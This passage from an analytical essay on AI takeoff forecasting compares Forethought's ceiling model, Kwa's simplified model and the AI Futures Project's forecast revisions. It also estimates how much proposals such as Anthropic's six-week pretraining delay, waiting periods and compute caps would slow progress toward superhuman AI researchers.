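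Acceleration matters much more for the four-month figures. A constant speedup would give only a 21 percent chance of three years' progress in four months, about half of what the simulation gives, and no chance of ten years' progress. But the probability that progress accelerates depends on the range assumed for *r*. On a logarithmic scale, 58 percent of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. The range from 0.5 to 2, which Eth and Davidson had settled on for fixed hardware, would have given exactly 50 percent.

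Even when progress accelerates, the assumed ceiling usually ends the acceleration early. Since *r* falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, a run that starts with *r* at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the ceiling is ten factors of ten away, software improves about 46-fold before progress starts to slow. A run that starts at 2 accelerates for half the distance. The ceiling also prevents progress from being thirty times as fast, because thirty years' worth would need thirty factors of ten and the highest ceiling in the simulation is sixteen.

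### Rough guesses in a precise model

Forethought estimated that the first AI to automate research would be about four orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person. It estimated that training efficiency could improve by another four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the human level. The second estimate combines guesses about separate gains, such as a factor of 3 to 300 from better training data and 3 to 30 from learning algorithms better than the brain's.

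One reader asked why the last factor could not be 300, or three million, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. The reader complained more broadly that the simulation and its equations make numbers based on very little look rigorous, and that people who see only the headline probabilities will overestimate the evidence behind them.

One of the paper's authors replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the paper's length goes into estimating the inputs. The author said that leaving out the simulation would have made the reasoning harder to check and stopped others from trying their own numbers. The author agreed that the guess about the brain's learning algorithms was especially weak, and that a fair range for the ceiling would be much wider, which would raise the probability of very dramatic takeoffs. But the author still thought the paper contained real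 evidence about the limits. Ten orders of magnitude is more than many technologies have ever gained in efficiency, so returns could well fall below the threshold along the way.

Publishing the ranges does make the forecast easier to criticise, since anyone can see which range produces which result. The reader's objection most weakens the probabilities for ten or more years of progress. A higher ceiling would hardly change the chance of three years' progress in one, because that chance depends almost entirely on the initial speedup.

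### Eight parameters instead of thirty-three

Another way to test a forecast is to simplify the model and see whether the answer changes. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR spent about fifteen hours building an eight-parameter alternative to the 33-parameter AI Futures Model. Kwa thought the larger model depended too much on the length of software tasks that AI can complete. One parameter in that model, which sets whether this length grows faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date for fully automating coding from 2028 to 2049.

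In Kwa's model, the share of research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People work only on the remaining tasks, and an equation like Jones's gives the rate of software progress from their labour and the available compute. The median run passes 99 percent automation of AI research in late 2032. In most runs, AI efficiency improves by a factor of between a thousand and ten million by 2035.

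Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions. Task length grows no faster than exponentially, and software efficiency starts out improving fivefold a year. The share of research that AI can do approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Plentiful work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. Kwa's use of a Cobb-Douglas function to combine labour and compute is less conservative than the larger model, which treats them as mild complements. Kwa also left out superhuman research taste, which could make takeoff faster than the model predicts.

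The smaller model still depends heavily on a guess about how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Across Kwa's range for this parameter, raising the automated share from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and raising it from 50 to 99 percent takes between about a thousand and 240 million times as much. If effective compute kept growing at the pace Kwa assumes for early 2026, about thirteenfold a year, the thousandfold increase would take 2.7 years and the 240-million-fold increase 7.5. Kwa found that this parameter and β, which sets how fast ideas get harder to find, had the largest effects on the date.

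Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification, which suggests that most of its 33 parameters are not essential to the forecast. That robustness is only weak evidence that the forecast is right. Kwa's model uses the same kind of growth equation, takes many of its parameter values from other forecasters' models, and approximates the AI Futures Model's assumed compute growth after 2030. If a shared assumption is wrong, both models will be wrong in the same direction.

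That may already have happened. In Kwa's model, with staff and compute held constant, automating a share *f* of the tasks makes software improve faster by a factor of:

(1/(1 − f))^α

Here α is the weight on labour, which Kwa puts between about 0.1 and 0.35. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that AI had made overall progress there about 1.7 times as fast, which would mean it sped up software progress by at least as much. Even with α at 0.35, AI would have to do 78 percent of the research to produce that speedup. Kwa had assumed 25 to 50 percent in January 2026. Either automation advanced much faster than expected, the model's weight on labour is too low, or METR's estimate is too high. Kwa had considered testing the model on data from before 2026, but AI had automated too little research by then to provide much of a test.

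### Nineteen months of revisions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much such models change as evidence arrives. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast a superhuman coder in March 2027. In December 2025, the project's new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

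Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. Quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo revised to about 75 percent in July as more data came in. At the 65 percent pace, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, not accounting for slower growth in compute and staff.

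By then the forecasts were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reviewed the evidence since December and moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August Lifland and colleagues moved their dates slightly earlier again. The main change was to their method, because they had come to distrust task length as a guide.

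The largest revision came in November, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

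Their model had not predicted this. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They looked for the cause in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion.

The new forecast uses only the runs of the old model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. The median run reached a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May gave later dates, because the speedup grew more slowly in the remaining runs. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027, based on research taste, to mid-2028, based on engineers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

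Filtering works well if the model is sound and only its parameters are uncertain. But an outcome that was very unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose part of Anthropic's acceleration came from a new training method rather than from AI's help with research. The filter would then select runs that overstate how much AI helps research, and those runs would predict too fast a takeoff.

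In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that many forecasters had failed to believe what AI companies had been saying for months and were only belatedly correcting for it. He thought the correction was in the right direction but possibly too large, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He noted that when progress is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can move a date dramatically.

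These revisions mostly concern when takeoff starts. They are less informative about how long it would last, because no forecaster has yet seen an AI that can replace a company's researchers. But the forecast start has moved from 2027 to around 2029 and back within nineteen months, a shift longer than the whole takeoff in *AI 2027*.

### Do good short-term forecasts support a takeoff model?

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen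 months.

Todd's own forecasts were better than most. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking at the time of use, and better software for running AI as agents. All four have continued so far. But Todd's forecast of AI capabilities by the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, was also too low.

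This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that progress is about to slow down. It is much weaker evidence for any particular model of takeoff, because models that predict different takeoffs can give similar forecasts for the next year. Over the eighteen months Todd examined, compute, spending and staff were all growing quickly, and AI contributed substantially to research only towards the end. Someone who expected existing trends to continue, or who was optimistic about AI in general, could have forecast that period well without knowing anything about *r*, the length of a generation or the distance to a ceiling.

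A correct forecast is stronger evidence for a model when rival models gave the outcome a lower probability. Suppose one model predicts that acceleration will sustain itself and another predicts that it will soon fade. If the first gave a 30 percent chance to progress as fast as that of 2026 and the second gave it 20 percent, someone who initially thought the two models equally likely to be right should now give the first a 60 percent chance. The same evidence would settle the question only if the second model had given such progress a probability near zero.

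In July 2026, capabilities and other visible outcomes were advancing at about three-quarters of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. In November, however, the speedup in research from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland and colleagues. The second measure is closer to what a takeoff model needs to predict correctly, and the forecasters' latest model failed on it.

### A six-week delay that costs three days

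Policy proposals also test the models, since a model has to represent the part of the process that a policy changes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

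The estimate is so low mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and existing AI systems can keep running experiments, improving reinforcement learning and finding better training methods. When pretraining starts in January, it can use everything they have found since November, so the new model arrives late but should be better than it would have been without the delay. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

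A simple calculation shows how large that loss could be. If a new model makes research faster by a fraction *x*, having it six weeks late costs:

42 · x/(1 + x) days

A delay of two to three days corresponds to an *x* of 5 to 8 percent. If the new model would have made research 50 percent faster, the delay would be two weeks, and if it would have doubled the speed, three weeks. If the dangerous capability could only come from that training run, the delay would be the full six weeks.

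Lifland's estimate therefore depends on treating progress as many small improvements from several sources, with pretraining as only one of them. This is reasonable if fine-tuning and better software around existing models can keep improving AI's research ability, but less so if large pretraining runs produce jumps that nothing else can replace. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is consistent with both possibilities. Lifland thought the model was slightly underestimating the delay.

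The same group's models give much larger effects for policies that act directly on research. Amodei had also proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Lifland estimated that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A 14-day version, which Anthropic is trying, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the policy stayed in place throughout takeoff.

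A 14-day wait can therefore slow progress more than a six-week delay, because the wait applies repeatedly. AI researchers always work with systems that are two weeks out of date, and the gap between those systems and the best ones widens as progress speeds up. Limiting compute has an even greater effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a rule capping research into new capabilities at 15 percent of each company's compute would delay the takeoff by a year. Such a rule would slow both the experiments and the AI systems that run them.

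Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model themselves. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research would continue with a deployed model only slightly behind the newest. Their results are close to Lifland's, which is a useful check on the calculation. But both used the same model, so any error in the model's estimate of how much each new generation of AI contributes would affect both results.

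Anthropic could test that assumption when its delayed model is ready by comparing research teams that use it with teams that still use the old one. If the teams with the new model worked only 5 to 8 percent faster, the delay would have set research back about as little as Lifland estimated. If they worked 50 percent faster, it would have set research back two weeks, and the forecasters would have reason to give individual training runs more weight in their takeoff models.
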